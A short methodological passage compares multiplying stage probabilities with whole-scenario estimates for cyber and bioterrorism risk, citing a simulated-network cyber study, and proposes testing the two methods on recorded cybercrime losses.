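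A sensitivity test inside one model can give a narrow range that excludes the answer from another method. In their cyber calculation, Anterola and colleagues get a success probability of 8.4% by multiplying the probabilities of the stages and 60% from complete runs on a simulated network. When they varied two of the stages, movement between computers and removal of data, the product ranged only from about 5% to 12%. The comparison between the two methods is imperfect because the stage estimates came from a ransomware model and the complete runs had a different goal.

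The choice of method matters less for bioterrorism than the argument implies, because the attempt rate, one of the two largest sources of uncertainty, is close to a direct judgement about something nobody has measured. Breaking the problem down isolates that judgement without making it more accurate. Cybercrime would be better for comparing the methods. Researchers could randomly assign experts to estimate either the components or the total for a series of losses that is recorded every year, then check which group's estimates were closer to the recorded totals.
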